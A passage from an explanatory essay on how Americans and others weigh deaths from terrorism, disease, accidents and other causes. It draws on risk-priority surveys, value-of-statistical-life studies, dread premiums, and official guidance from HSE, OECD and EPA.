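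The respondents knew a fair amount about death tolls. Their scores for perceived deaths correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of actual deaths, and they chose the deadlier risk 72 percent of the time. Republicans and Democrats did about equally well. The table shows how eight of the 100 risks ranked, with 1 as the highest.

| Risk | Actual deaths | Perceived deaths | Unfairness to victims | Government responsibility | Spending priority |
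|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 73 | 51 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Warfare | 74 | 52 | 19 | 7 | 24 |
| Tornadoes | 72 | 53 | 41 | 97 | 84 |
| Bicycle accidents | 63 | 54 | 92 | 93 | 96 |
| Cancer | 2 | 2 | 3 | 32 | 1 |
| Heart disease | 1 | 3 | 17 | 36 | 2 |
| Smoking | 3 | 1 | 72 | 35 | 45 |
| Car accidents | 27 | 5 | 25 | 40 | 48 |

Respondents thought terrorism, warfare, tornadoes and bicycle accidents killed similar numbers of people, yet their priority rankings for these four risks ranged from 3rd to 96th. They also ranked terrorism far above car accidents, which they knew killed many more people.

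Cancer and heart disease both ranked above terrorism, so these Americans did not want the government to neglect common diseases. But heart disease scored 0.81 for priority and terrorism 0.80, even though heart disease kills nearly 700,000 people a year and terrorists kill an average of 70. These scores imply that respondents gave each terrorism death far more weight. If equal scores meant equal budgets, the government would spend about 10,000 times as much per death on terrorism as on heart disease.

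Perhaps respondents thought terrorism kills few people only because the government already spends so much to prevent it. The question about an extra $1 billion partly tests this, because it concerns new spending. Terrorism fell only from third place to seventh, and the two sets of priority scores were almost perfectly correlated.

Friedman then used regression to find the weighted sum of the other scores that best predicted priority. With three scores, the equation was:

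priority = −0.07 + 0.29 × harm + 0.48 × unfairness + 0.37 × responsibility

Terrorism scored 0.48 for harm, 0.84 for unfairness and 0.85 for responsibility. The equation that combines these scores predicts a priority of 0.79, while one that uses harm alone predicts 0.49. Across all 100 risks, harm alone accounted for about a third of the variation in priority, and the three scores together accounted for 83 percent.

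The main analysis also included disaster potential, expected growth, worry and five categories of risk, such as violent and health risks. Unfairness had a weight of 0.41, responsibility 0.34 and harm only 0.11. The pattern was similar in separate analyses of 15 groups of respondents, including Republicans, Democrats, and people with and without college degrees.

### How far the survey supports the conclusion

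The weight on harm is low partly because the equation also includes worry and the other measures. It fell from 0.29 to 0.11 when Friedman added them. If people worry about a risk because they think it harms many people, holding worry constant leaves out part of the influence of harm.

Harm can also affect priority by influencing judgments about unfairness and responsibility. The supplement to *Priorities for Preventive Action* describes a follow-up survey in which 500 people gave reasons for their choices. The most common main reason for holding the government responsible, given in 22 percent of comparisons, was that a risk affects many people. This was also the main reason for 16 percent of judgments about unfairness. Unfairness still had more weight than harm in both equations, but harm, unfairness and responsibility are less separate than they appear in the equations.

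A larger problem is that a ranking doesn't show how far off people's estimates are. In the 1978 experiments on judged frequency, people estimated that heart disease killed about 38 times as many Americans as tornadoes, when it killed about 8,200 times as many. They would have answered Friedman's question about these two risks correctly. But a person with those beliefs who gave every death equal weight would spend about 200 times too much on tornadoes relative to heart disease.

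Friedman replies that a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate risks cannot explain priorities that seem unrelated to danger, because misestimates could explain them only if people were wrong about which risks are deadlier. This is a good answer for terrorism and car accidents, which respondents ranked correctly. It is less convincing for terrorism and heart disease, where the puzzle is the size of the gap and not its direction.

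The respondents also held some doubtful beliefs about terrorism. It ranked 73rd in actual deaths, so a fully informed group would have chosen it as the deadlier risk in about 27 percent of comparisons, but the respondents chose it in half. This error may have little to do with terrorism, because careless answers pull every score towards 0.5 and respondents ranked tornadoes too high by almost as many places. More importantly, they ranked terrorism first among the risks likely to get worse. Unlike a judgment about fairness, that prediction can turn out to be false. In the main equation, the expectation that terrorism will get worse adds about 0.06 to its priority compared with an average risk, while unfairness adds 0.14 and responsibility 0.12.

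The data are correlational, and Friedman acknowledges that people may call a risk unfair to justify a policy they already support. But Friedman found the same pattern using only the first set of questions each person answered, so the pattern does not depend on people adjusting their answers to match earlier ones. Nuclear war ranked first for government responsibility but 21st for priority, which suggests that respondents did not equate responsibility with spending. Still, someone who had favoured counter-terrorism since 2001 could have held all of these opinions before taking the survey.

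Friedman considers it likely that the media also influence value judgments about unfairness and responsibility. Across the 100 risks, the number of mentions in American newspapers correlated with priority at 0.55, compared with 0.31 for actual deaths, and also with unfairness (0.43) and responsibility (0.47). If the media do influence these judgments, coverage could affect priorities even where it does not distort people's estimates of frequency.

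### Forced choices and the strength of a preference

A score based on forced choices measures how many people prefer one option, but not how strongly. If 80 percent of respondents would spend more on preventing terrorism than on a typical alternative, terrorism's score is 0.80, whether they would spend slightly more or a hundred times more.

In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, Erlandsson (2021) measured how common such preferences are and whether people keep them when doing so means saving fewer lives. In ten studies, 9,187 online participants considered hypothetical medical projects. Some rated a single project from 0 to 100. Others saw two side by side, rated them and divided money between them. A third set had to choose one of the two. Either the projects all treated the same number of patients, or those for the group Erlandsson expected people to favour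 treated fewer.

| Expected favourites and alternative | Chose favourites, equal numbers | Chose favourites, fewer treated | Money for favourites, fewer treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives over strangers | 86% | 70% (1 against 3) | 54% |
| Children over adults | 89% | 60% (4 against 6) | 52% |
| Patients with healthy habits over smokers and drinkers | 81% | 59% (4 against 6) | 50% |
| Fellow citizens over foreigners | 85% | 47% (4 against 6) | 49% |
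| Women over men | 78% | 31% (4 against 6) | 44% |
| Identified over unidentified children with cancer | 73% | 13% (1 against 3) | 31% |

A forced choice can make a weak preference look strong. Participants rated the project for women and the project for men almost identically and split the money almost evenly between them, but 78 percent chose the women's project when they had to pick one. When the men's project treated six patients instead of four, most chose it instead.

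The preferences in Friedman's survey may be stronger than those in Erlandsson's study, since respondents ranked terrorism above risks they thought were far deadlier. But Erlandsson told participants how many patients each project would treat, while Friedman's respondents had to guess what the money would achieve. Some may have ranked car accidents low because they doubted that more spending would prevent many of them.

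### Intent and human agency

Terrorism, unlike disease, involves an intent to kill. Some pairs of risks in Friedman's list nearly isolate this difference. Biological terrorism and pandemics both involve the spread of disease, neither had killed any Americans in the year he used, and respondents gave them nearly equal scores for harm (0.30 and 0.29). Yet biological terrorism ranked 14th for priority and pandemics ranked 37th. Respondents thought biological terrorism was more unfair to its victims and more the government's responsibility. But they also thought it was more likely to get worse, so intent was not the only difference.

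Recklessness also seems to matter. Drunk driving cannot kill more people than car accidents as a whole, because it is one cause of them, but it ranked 23rd for priority while car accidents ranked 48th. It also ranked 6th for unfairness, compared with 25th for car accidents.

In the follow-up survey, people gave deliberate harm as their main reason for 10 percent of judgments about unfairness, and lack of control over exposure for 21 percent. These figures probably understate how much intent matters in judgments about terrorism, because nobody deliberately causes most of the 100 risks.

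Experiments give more mixed results. People react much more strongly to radiation from nuclear waste than to an equal risk from natural radon. But Erlandsson cites a 2011 study in which Zagefka and colleagues found that people gave more help to victims of natural disasters than to victims of civil war. Participants believed that disaster victims were less responsible for their situation and did more to help themselves.

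These findings are compatible if concern depends on who gets the blame. A terrorist attack has a clear culprit, and nobody blames the office workers who died. In a civil war, outsiders may suspect that the victims took part or supported one side. But none of these comparisons varies intent alone, so they cannot show how much more weight people give a death because someone meant to cause it.

### The victim's own fault

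In Erlandsson's study of fault, one project treated patients who had become ill despite exercising and eating well, and the other treated patients who smoked, drank and ate too much. People who saw only one project gave the two groups similar ratings, 64 for the patients with healthy habits and 65 for the others. People who could compare the projects gave 58 percent of the money to the patients with healthy habits, and 81 percent chose those patients when they had to pick one project.

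The preference for patients with healthy habits largely disappeared when it meant treating four people instead of six. Participants then divided the money equally, and 59 percent chose the four. Erlandsson aimed for only 60 to 70 people in each such group, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The true figure could easily be 50 percent.

Fault helps to explain why Friedman's respondents ranked smoking only 45th for priority, even though they considered it the deadliest of all 100 risks. They ranked it 72nd for unfairness. They also took the number of deaths into account. Second-hand smoke ranked 13th for unfairness, since its victims have not chosen to smoke, but only 66th for priority. Respondents thought it killed far fewer people than smoking.

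People can also blame victims and still expect the government to act. Opioid and heroin overdoses ranked 68th for unfairness but 18th for government responsibility and 27th for priority.

Blaming victims for their diet or lack of exercise is a poor explanation for any neglect of heart disease, because people ranked the disease 17th for unfairness, above warfare and air pollution. They were less inclined to see it as the government's responsibility, ranking it 36th on that measure. This fits news coverage that treats chronic disease as a matter for individuals.

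### Age

People also give more weight to the deaths of the young. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) measured the difference in a telephone survey of about 1,000 American households in autumn 1991. Interviewers described two medical programmes that cost the same, one for diseases that kill 20-year-olds and one for diseases that kill 60-year-olds. The first would save 200 people, and the number saved by the second varied. In another version, 40-year-olds replaced the 20-year-olds.

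| 60-year-olds saved | Number per younger person saved | Chose to save 200 20-year-olds | Chose to save 200 40-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 95% | 92% |
| 250 | 1.25 | 84% | 89% |
| 400 | 2 | 85% | 86% |
| 600 | 3 | 86% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 56% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 48% | 39% |
| 3,500 | 17.5 | 45% | 45% |
| 6,000 | 30 | 40% | 40% |

The median respondent considered saving one 20-year-old equivalent to saving about seven 60-year-olds (the paper also gives the figure as eight). The median for saving one 40-year-old was also about seven 60-year-olds. Both ratios are much higher than a count of life-years would imply, since the researchers estimated that a 20-year-old has about three times as many years left as a 60-year-old, and a 40-year-old about twice as many.

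Respondents were deeply divided, and the median could arise even if very few of them believed that one young life is worth seven older ones. Forty percent would save 200 people aged 20 rather than 6,000 people aged 60, and tripling the older group from 2,000 to 6,000 changed few minds. Most of the others switched to saving the older group when it was between three and five times as large as the younger one.

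Cropper and colleagues also reported a ratio of eleven to one for 30-year-olds and estimated that people most want to save those aged about 28. Respondents might value young parents especially highly, but the peak may also partly reflect a difference between samples. The figure for 30-year-olds came from a separate poll in the Washington area, while those for 20- and 40-year-olds came from the national survey.

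Self-interest does not seem to explain the results, because older respondents were as willing as younger ones to favour the young. Later studies also find a preference for the young. *Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making*, a 2023 review, cites the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people around the world judged whom a self-driving car should spare and strongly favoured children. But the size of the preference depends on the question. The review also describes a study in which 57 percent of American participants said that treating 100 children and treating 100 adults were equally worthwhile. When the same people had to choose, the vast majority chose the children.

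Age can account for only a small part of the difference in concern between September 11 and heart disease. About 82 percent of Americans who die of heart disease are 65 or older. If each of those deaths counted one-seventh as much as a younger person's, the 694,708 heart disease deaths in 2025 would be equivalent to about 206,000 deaths of younger people. That is still about 70 times the September 11 death toll, compared with about 230 times if all deaths count equally.

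### Nationality and family

Nationality had less influence than family in Erlandsson's experiments. People who saw only one project rated it no higher when it helped fellow citizens than when it helped foreigners. When they had to choose between treating six fellow citizens and six foreigners, 85 percent chose their fellow citizens, but only 47 percent did so when the choice was between four fellow citizens and six foreigners.

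Seventy percent of participants chose to treat one relative over three strangers. Even those who saw only one of the two projects rated treating one relative slightly higher than treating three strangers.

The bias towards compatriots seems far weaker here than the regional bias in American television coverage of foreign disasters. Participants in an experiment know they are choosing between lives and may want to appear fair, while viewers and editors seldom face such an explicit choice.

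Group membership within a country may also affect how people see risks. In Friedman's survey, non-white respondents ranked lethal force by police 15th for unfairness and 6th for priority, while white respondents ranked it 59th and 58th. This gap could reflect sympathy for one's own group, or differences in personal risk, experience or information.

Nationality may help explain why an attack in New York affects Americans more than an equally deadly one abroad. It cannot explain why they respond so differently to terrorism and heart disease at home, since most victims of both are American.

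### Identified victims

Psychologists have long argued that people do more to help an identified victim, a particular person often presented with a name or photograph, than a statistical one. This is hard to test because a name or photograph also reveals details such as age or sex, and people may be responding to those instead.

In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested whether people are more generous to victims who have already been selected, even when they are told no personal details about them. In a laboratory experiment, participants were more willing to compensate those who lost money if the losers had already been picked at random than if they were about to be. In a field study, people gave more to a charity when it had already selected the family that would benefit than when it had not yet done so.

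*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) examined whether people could correct for their tendency to give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. Those who learned about this tendency gave less to identified victims but no more to statistical ones, so total giving fell. The researchers concluded that careful thought can suppress sympathy for an identified person without creating any for statistical victims.

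Later evidence has been much less favourable. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results from 22 experiments, Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation. In one of the largest studies, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same experiments and found moderate evidence that researchers had selectively published positive results. After allowing for this, they estimated an average correlation of 0.002.

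Their own repeat of the 2007 work also failed to find the effect. FORRT's page on *Sympathy and callousness* reports that identification explained none of the variation in their data, with an upper limit of 0.3 percent.

Kogut and Ritov reported in 2005 that identifying victims makes people willing to give more only when there is a single victim. But when one of their experiments was repeated with 1,835 Americans, neither identifying sick children nor describing one child instead of eight changed how much of an imagined $5 people would donate.

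People may still modestly prefer identified victims when the numbers are equal. In Erlandsson's studies, people who read about three identified children with cancer rated the project at 87, compared with 80 for three unidentified children, although they did not give it significantly more money. Small and Loewenstein's narrower finding about victims whom chance has already picked may also hold, since the failed replications identified victims through personal details such as names and photographs. But the popular claim that people would rather help one named person than several unnamed ones is poorly supported, because only 13 percent of Erlandsson's participants chose one identified child over three unidentified ones.

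Even a strong preference for helping identified victims over statistical ones would not explain much of the spending on counter-terrorism. The victims named and pictured in newspapers after September 11 were already dead, so no policy could help them. The people airport screening might save are statistical victims, just like the people treatment for high blood pressure might save.

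## What people would pay or trade to prevent different deaths

Friedman's survey showed which risks Americans most want the government to reduce, but not how much more they value preventing one death than another. Economists try to measure that difference by asking how much money people would pay for a lower risk of death, or how many deaths from one cause they would leave unprevented to prevent deaths from another.

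### Willingness to pay and risk-risk trade-offs

Much of the evidence on willingness to pay comes from wages. Suppose workers in a dangerous job face an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year and earn $650 more than similar workers in safe jobs. Dividing $650 by 1/10,000 gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $6.5 million. Real studies use statistical controls to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of education, industry and other factors. *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) compared four reviews of such studies, whose best estimates ranged from $2 million to $11.1 million in 2008 dollars. It recommended $6.5 million, based on a single study with better data on job risks.

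Researchers can learn little from wages about what people would pay to prevent terrorism deaths, because few jobs differ measurably in the risk of dying in an attack. They therefore use willingness-to-pay surveys, in which they describe a small reduction in risk and ask people what they would pay for it. As in Zeckhauser and Sunstein's arsenic experiment, the answers often change far less than the size of the reduction does, so the VSL depends on which reduction the researcher asks about.

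A risk-risk trade-off avoids money. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a programme that prevents 100 deaths from cause A and an equally expensive one that prevents 200 deaths from cause B. For her, each death from A has the weight of two deaths from B:

trade-off rate = 200 ÷ 100 = 2

If her VSL for cause B is $6.5 million, her VSL for cause A is $13 million.

Researchers can also ask about a person's own risk, as McDonald, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions*, did with cancer and road accidents. In the standard theory, the harm from a higher risk is the increase in probability multiplied by how much worse that death would be than staying alive. If two increases seem equally bad, then:

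cancer increase × loss from a cancer death = road increase × loss from a road death

If someone finds an extra 100 in 60 million risk of dying on the road just as acceptable as an extra 50 in 60 million risk of dying from cancer, they consider the cancer death twice as bad.

People may answer questions about public programmes and personal risk differently. Someone who never travels by train doesn't personally benefit from safer railways, but may still want the government to prevent other people's deaths.

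### Terrorism, traffic accidents and natural disasters

The economist W. Kip Viscusi used risk-risk trade-offs to study terrorism in a survey of 1,108 Americans, published in 2009. According to Robinson and colleagues, Viscusi reminded respondents how many people had died on September 11. Respondents then chose between two policies that cost the same, one to prevent deaths from terrorism and the other to prevent traffic deaths. Other questions concerned natural disasters. The number of deaths each policy would prevent varied, so Viscusi could estimate how much each additional death prevented raised the chance that people would choose that policy. The trade-off rate between two causes of death is the ratio of these effects.

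People valued preventing a death from terrorism about as much as preventing a traffic death, and almost twice as much as preventing a death in a natural disaster. Vanderbilt Law School, where Viscusi teaches, reports that even people who faced little risk from terrorism valued preventing terrorism deaths more than natural disaster deaths. Viscusi's explanations include dread, lack of control and the belief that some disaster victims chose to live in dangerous places because they expected help afterwards.

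These rates are far smaller than the 10,000-fold difference that Friedman's priority scores could imply between terrorism and heart disease. Friedman's respondents also ranked terrorism far above car accidents, whereas Viscusi's, who knew how many deaths each policy would prevent, treated a terrorism death and a traffic death alike. People who want more money for counter-terrorism may therefore have goals other than preventing deaths, such as punishing the attackers or reducing fear. Seeing explicit numbers may also lead people to weight deaths equally, as it may have done in the British studies of large accidents.

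The survey has limits as evidence about terrorism in general. Robinson and colleagues question whether people would have answered the same way if Viscusi had described a wider range of attacks than just September 11. The survey also gave respondents definite numbers of deaths, which no counter-terrorism agency can supply.

Robinson and colleagues compare this result with others from high-income countries. The table gives a selection. Each ratio is the value of preventing a death from the first cause listed divided by the value of preventing a death from the second.

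| Comparison | Country | Participants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism and traffic accidents | United States | 1,108 | about 1 |
| Terrorism and natural disasters | United States | 1,108 | about 2 |
| Air travel and taxi travel | Sweden | 996 | 2 |
| Nuclear disasters and routine fossil fuel generation | Japan | 1,513 | 60 |

Only the Japanese ratio is close to as large as the gaps in news coverage or spending. Robinson and colleagues attribute it to people not considering how unlikely a nuclear disaster was. If so, it is an example of probability neglect and weak evidence of how much worse people consider a death from radiation.

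### Mass shootings and beliefs about risk

In a later survey, published in 2021, Viscusi and Dalafave found that people consistently gave more weight to preventing deaths in mass shootings than deaths from international terrorism. Even those who thought international terrorism was the greater threat to themselves did so. Both kinds of attack are deliberate and can kill many people at once, so these features cannot easily explain why the trade-off rate was not about 1.

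*The Locus of Dread for Mass Shooting Risks* (Dalafave and Viscusi, 2023) compared mass shootings with other firearm homicides using three surveys, some run before and some after the 2022 shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde. The odds that a respondent considered mass shootings a greater risk than other firearm homicides more than doubled after those shootings. The table shows how people chose between two policies, using corrected figures from the paper's *Errata* (2024).

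| Mass shooting deaths prevented | Other firearm homicides prevented | Chose to prevent mass shootings | Equally good | Chose to prevent other homicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 23% | 53% | 24% |
| 30 | 20 | 55% | 16% | 28% |
| 20 | 30 | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| 50 | 20 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 20 | 50 | 26% | 11% | 63% |

The answers are close to symmetrical, so on average people gave the two kinds of death roughly equal weight. But 26 percent would prevent 20 deaths in mass shootings rather than 50 other homicides, and 30 percent would prevent 20 other homicides rather than 50 deaths in mass shootings. It seems unlikely that more than half the public holds such strong and opposite preferences, and many of these respondents probably answered carelessly or did not believe the numbers.

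Respondents who thought mass shootings were the greater threat both to themselves and to the public did place a premium on preventing those deaths. They treated the number of mass shooting deaths prevented as if it were 37.5 percent higher than the survey stated, so they responded to 20 deaths as if they were 27.5.

Researchers can mistake a belief about the number of deaths for a preference about which deaths to prevent. Suppose a respondent counts every death equally but thinks that mass shootings are more common than the researchers claim. When asked about preventing 20 mass-shooting deaths, she assumes that the true number is higher and answers on that basis. Her answers suggest a trade-off rate of 1.375, even though she has no preference between causes of death.

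A regulator would be wrong to raise the VSL for mass shootings by 37.5 percent because of such answers. The regulator's analysts would already have estimated how many deaths a rule would prevent, so the higher VSL would count some deaths that nobody expects to occur. Giving people better information would be a more suitable response. If people still wanted to give mass shooting deaths extra weight after accepting the correct numbers, the regulator would have to decide whether to respect that preference.

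The beliefs may not have caused the premium in Dalafave and Viscusi's comparison, because people who care more about mass shootings for other reasons may also be more inclined to call them a serious threat. Still, whether beliefs about risk explain a premium is important for terrorism, because Americans greatly overestimated their own risk after September 11. Viscusi's 2009 analysis allowed for differences in respondents' beliefs about risk and still found a premium for preventing terrorism deaths over natural disaster deaths.

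### Separating dread from baseline risk

A survey may also show no premium for preventing deaths that people dread if their own risk is low. Trains may frighten people more than cars, but most people are much less likely to die in a train crash. If they care more about reducing risks that are already high, this could offset the effect of dread. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006) tried to separate the two effects in *Dread risks*. They defined "dread" as everything people feel about a cause of death except its probability, including feelings about pain, blame and lack of control.

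Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), commissioned the work. The researchers told participants the average annual risk of dying from each of nine causes, all of which kill quickly. For example, the risk was 1,400 in 50 million for people in cars, 250 in 50 million for murder and 40 in 50 million for rail accidents. Participants then estimated how far their own risk differed from the average, and the researchers based later questions on these personal figures.

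Next came questions about causes with labels such as "Accident B" and "Accident C". Participants saw the baseline risk of each but did not know which cause it belonged to. They chose which risk they would rather see increase, and the researchers raised the increase in the chosen risk until they switched. Later they answered similar questions with the causes named. Any change between the two sets of answers should reflect dread:

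dread effect = ratio with causes named ÷ ratio without names

For example, suppose a man would accept an increase of 20 in 50 million in an unnamed low risk rather than an increase of 10 in 50 million in an unnamed high risk, which gives the low risk half the weight of the high one. When he learns that the low risk is rail accidents and the high one is car accidents, he becomes indifferent between equal increases. The ratio of the low risk's weight to the high risk's has risen from 0.5 to 1, so the dread effect is 2. A survey that named the causes from the start would have found only the ratio of 1, which shows no premium.

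Chilton and colleagues found that people strongly dreaded some causes of death, but that low baseline risks largely cancelled the effect of this dread in several cases. They concluded that an agency could justify a dread premium only case by case. According to Robinson and colleagues, the dread effect relative to pedestrian accidents was between 0.8 and 1.9 for murder, drowning, household accidents and several other causes, but 5.8 for fires in public places and 8.7 for rail accidents. The figure for murder is especially relevant to terrorism because it suggests that an intent to kill less than doubles the weight people give a death.

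The larger numbers deserve some distrust, because the study had only 145 participants and some of them followed simple rules that led to irrational answers. The effect of baseline risk is also suspicious. If the two risks are independent, a person who only wants to survive should slightly prefer an increase in the lower one, because an extra risk does no harm to someone who would have died of the other cause anyway. But with baselines of 1,400 and 40 in 50 million, this changes the ratio by only about three parts in 100,000. A baseline effect large enough to cancel strong dread must come mostly from something else, perhaps a feeling that a low risk has more room to rise.

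### Deaths from disease

Chilton and colleagues excluded slow deaths because the illness before death would have complicated the comparison. HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* describes a second study in the same programme. That study covered lung and breast cancer and asked people to answer as citizens setting priorities for everyone.

In *Dread and Risk Elimination Premium for the Value of a Statistical Life*, Olofsson, Gerdtham and colleagues (2019) asked 500 Swedes aged 50 to 74 how much they would pay to reduce several risks. The value of a statistical life was 92 to 113 percent higher for cancer than for road deaths, 73 percent higher for sudden cardiac arrest and 118 percent higher for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Eliminating a risk entirely added about 20 percent to the value.

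The cardiac arrest result suggests that people do not undervalue preventing a heart death when asked to pay for it. If Viscusi's equal weight for terrorism and traffic deaths also held in Sweden, preventing a death from cardiac arrest would be worth more than preventing one from terrorism. This comparison is rough because it combines results from two countries and two methods. Swedes in this age group may also have been willing to pay more to avoid cardiac arrest because they thought it more likely to kill them than a traffic accident.

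Sudden cardiac arrest involves no long illness, so suffering before death cannot explain the premium people place on preventing it. With cancer, it is much harder to tell whether people are paying to avoid the illness, the death or the word "cancer". Olofsson and colleagues found a higher premium for the cancer that killed sooner after diagnosis. That seems to count against illness as the explanation, but a quicker death also leaves less time to live, which could itself raise the premium.

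McDonald and colleagues tried to isolate these components in a study of 157 residents of Newcastle, England, aged 30 to 50. Some questions compared deaths at different times, and others compared deaths that occurred at the same time but followed illnesses of different lengths. The table shows the average value of avoiding the first death relative to the second. In the first three rows, the person with cancer is ill for a year before dying.

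| Comparison | Average ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer and road deaths, both in the year after next | 9.3 | 4.8 to 18.2 |
| Cancer death in 10 years and road death in the coming year | 1.1 | 0.6 to 2.2 |
| Cancer death in 25 years and road death in the year after next | 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.57 |
| Cancer after one year of illness and after six months, both in 10 years | 8.2 | 4.5 to 14.9 |
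| Cancer and road deaths in 10 years, each after one to two weeks of illness | 0.94 | 0.61 to 1.45 |

When the illness lasted equally long, people treated cancer and road deaths alike, so the word "cancer" itself seems not to have affected their answers. A year of illness greatly raised the value people placed on avoiding a cancer death, but a ten-year delay cancelled the increase. Differences in how earlier studies described the illness and the delay may explain why some found that avoiding a cancer death was worth up to three times as much as avoiding a road death, while others found no difference.

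McDonald and colleagues represent the relationship as:

cancer VSL ÷ road VSL = (1 + x) ÷ (1 + r)^(T − t)

Here x is the premium for the illness and dread that come with cancer, r is the annual rate at which people discount later deaths, T is the year of the cancer death and t is the year of the road death. With a premium of 100 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, people would value preventing a cancer death 14 years after the road death about as much as preventing the road death.

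The formula describes the direction of the effects better than their size. People gave about 22 times as much weight to avoiding a cancer death two years from now as to avoiding one ten years from now, which implies an annual discount rate of 47 percent. Extending the longer delay to 25 years raised the ratio only to 26, which implies a rate of 15 percent, so no constant rate fits both answers.

It is also hard to believe that, if the date of death is the same, people consider a cancer death after a year of illness eight times as bad as one after six months. Some participants gave much more extreme answers, and a few would have accepted a five in six chance of dying from one cause to avoid an increase of less than one in a million in their chance of dying from another. The researchers removed the most extreme answers before calculating the averages in the table, but the method evidently confused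 some people.

### Age

Survey respondents strongly favour programmes that save younger people, but older people would not necessarily pay less for their own safety. An older person has fewer years left to lose, but may also have more savings and fewer other uses for the money. Robinson and colleagues report that in wage studies, the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises in early adulthood, peaks in middle age and then falls. Surveys that include retired people have produced conflicting results on whether it falls at all.

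If an agency gave every year of life the same value, the value of a statistical life (VSL) would depend on how many years a person had left. Ignoring discounting, a VSL of $6.5 million for someone with 40 years left implies $162,500 a year, or about $1.6 million for someone with ten years left. But people do not appear to value their remaining years at a constant rate, and an expert panel told EPA in 2007 that the evidence did not justify assuming that they do. The panel also found too little evidence to support a VSL that varies with age.

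Parents and other adults seem willing to pay more to protect children than to protect adults, perhaps about twice as much. Robinson and colleagues noted in 2010 that nobody had thoroughly evaluated this research. The Consumer Product Safety Commission later adopted a value for children that was twice the adult value, then withdrew it.

### Official multipliers for cancer and terrorism

A few governments have placed a higher value on preventing deaths from certain causes. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) valued preventing a road death at about £1 million and preventing a cancer death at twice as much. The European Commission recommended a cancer premium of 50 percent the same year. A 1985 British survey gave some support to HSE's choice. Respondents said they would pay nearly twice as much to prevent cancer deaths as to prevent the same number of road deaths.

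But a workplace rule that limits exposure to a carcinogen today may prevent deaths decades from now. McDonald and colleagues, whose work HSE funded, say symptoms usually appear 5 to 25 years after exposure. Their participants did not value preventing a cancer death ten years away significantly more than preventing an immediate road death, and they gave much less weight to preventing a cancer death 25 years away. On this evidence, doubling the value of preventing a cancer death makes sense only if the agency separately reduces the value of preventing deaths that occur later.

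In the United States, Robinson and colleagues considered whether the Department of Homeland Security should use a higher VSL for terrorism. They concluded that preventing a terrorism death might be worth more than the standard $6.5 million, "perhaps by a factor of two at most", and called for further research, though they are often described as proposing to double the figure. In Viscusi's survey, the only one they found on terrorism, people valued preventing terrorism deaths no more highly than preventing traffic deaths. The case for a higher value rested mainly on studies of other feared risks and on people's dislike of uncertain probabilities. In three studies, people placed a higher value on reducing a risk when it was more uncertain, but by a factor of two or less.

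Even doubling the value placed on preventing deaths from attacks could affect decisions about security. The department often cannot predict how much a rule will reduce the chance of an attack, so it uses break-even analysis to work out how large the reduction must be for the benefits to equal the costs. In its study of document checks at land borders, deaths accounted for $2.7 billion of the estimated $4.1 billion to $5.2 billion in losses from attacks. Doubling the value of those deaths would raise the total to between $6.8 billion and $7.9 billion, and the rule would break even with a reduction in risk 34 to 40 percent smaller.

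The most recent international guidance, *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, advises against such multipliers and recommends using the same VSL regardless of age, gender or cause of death. It is a chapter of a 2025 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. From studies published between 2009 and 2023, the OECD derived average VSLs of $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and $7.1 million for its members as a whole, in 2022 dollars.

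The OECD researchers found that cancer had a statistically significant effect on the value of a statistical life, but they advise against a cancer premium because cancers and their circumstances vary too much for a single multiplier. They also recommend adding treatment costs separately, without counting the illness twice. Their practical objection to a single multiplier leaves open whether people would pay more to avoid some cancers than to avoid a road accident.

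The OECD recommends adjusting the value of preventing a death for national income. Its global average is $2.7 million, less than a third of the American figure, because people in poorer countries can afford to pay less. Under this guidance, where people live can change the official value of preventing their deaths by more than most estimates of dread's effect.

### Deaths from air pollution since January 2026

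In January 2026 EPA made a much larger change for air pollution, as Bloomberg Government's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported. In its analysis of a rule for combustion turbines, which generate electricity, the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses prevented by reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that its earlier practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence".

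EPA objected to the uncertainty of the estimated benefits; it did not argue that a death from air pollution matters less than any other. It plans to keep reporting emissions until it is confident enough in its models to put a dollar value on them. Harvard's Salata Institute, which focuses on climate, therefore points out that the change goes well beyond the choice of a VSL. EPA still reports the cost of pollution controls in dollars, but preventing a death through cleaner air now adds nothing to the dollar benefits compared with that cost. The Department of Transportation, by contrast, counts $14.2 million for preventing a death on the roads.

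Viscusi told Newsday that using a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented." EPA replied, in a statement quoted by The Republic, that declining to put a dollar value on health effects did not mean ignoring them. Officials can consider health effects without a dollar figure, but then they have no common unit for comparing those effects with the cost of a rule.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA had reported ranges and tested its assumptions for decades. They also note that EPA still estimates the costs of regulation in dollars, although those are uncertain too. Hubbell once led the EPA team that built its software for estimating health benefits, which gives Hubbell some stake in the old method, but the point about costs is sound. Uncertainty is a reason to report a wide range for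 both costs and benefits.

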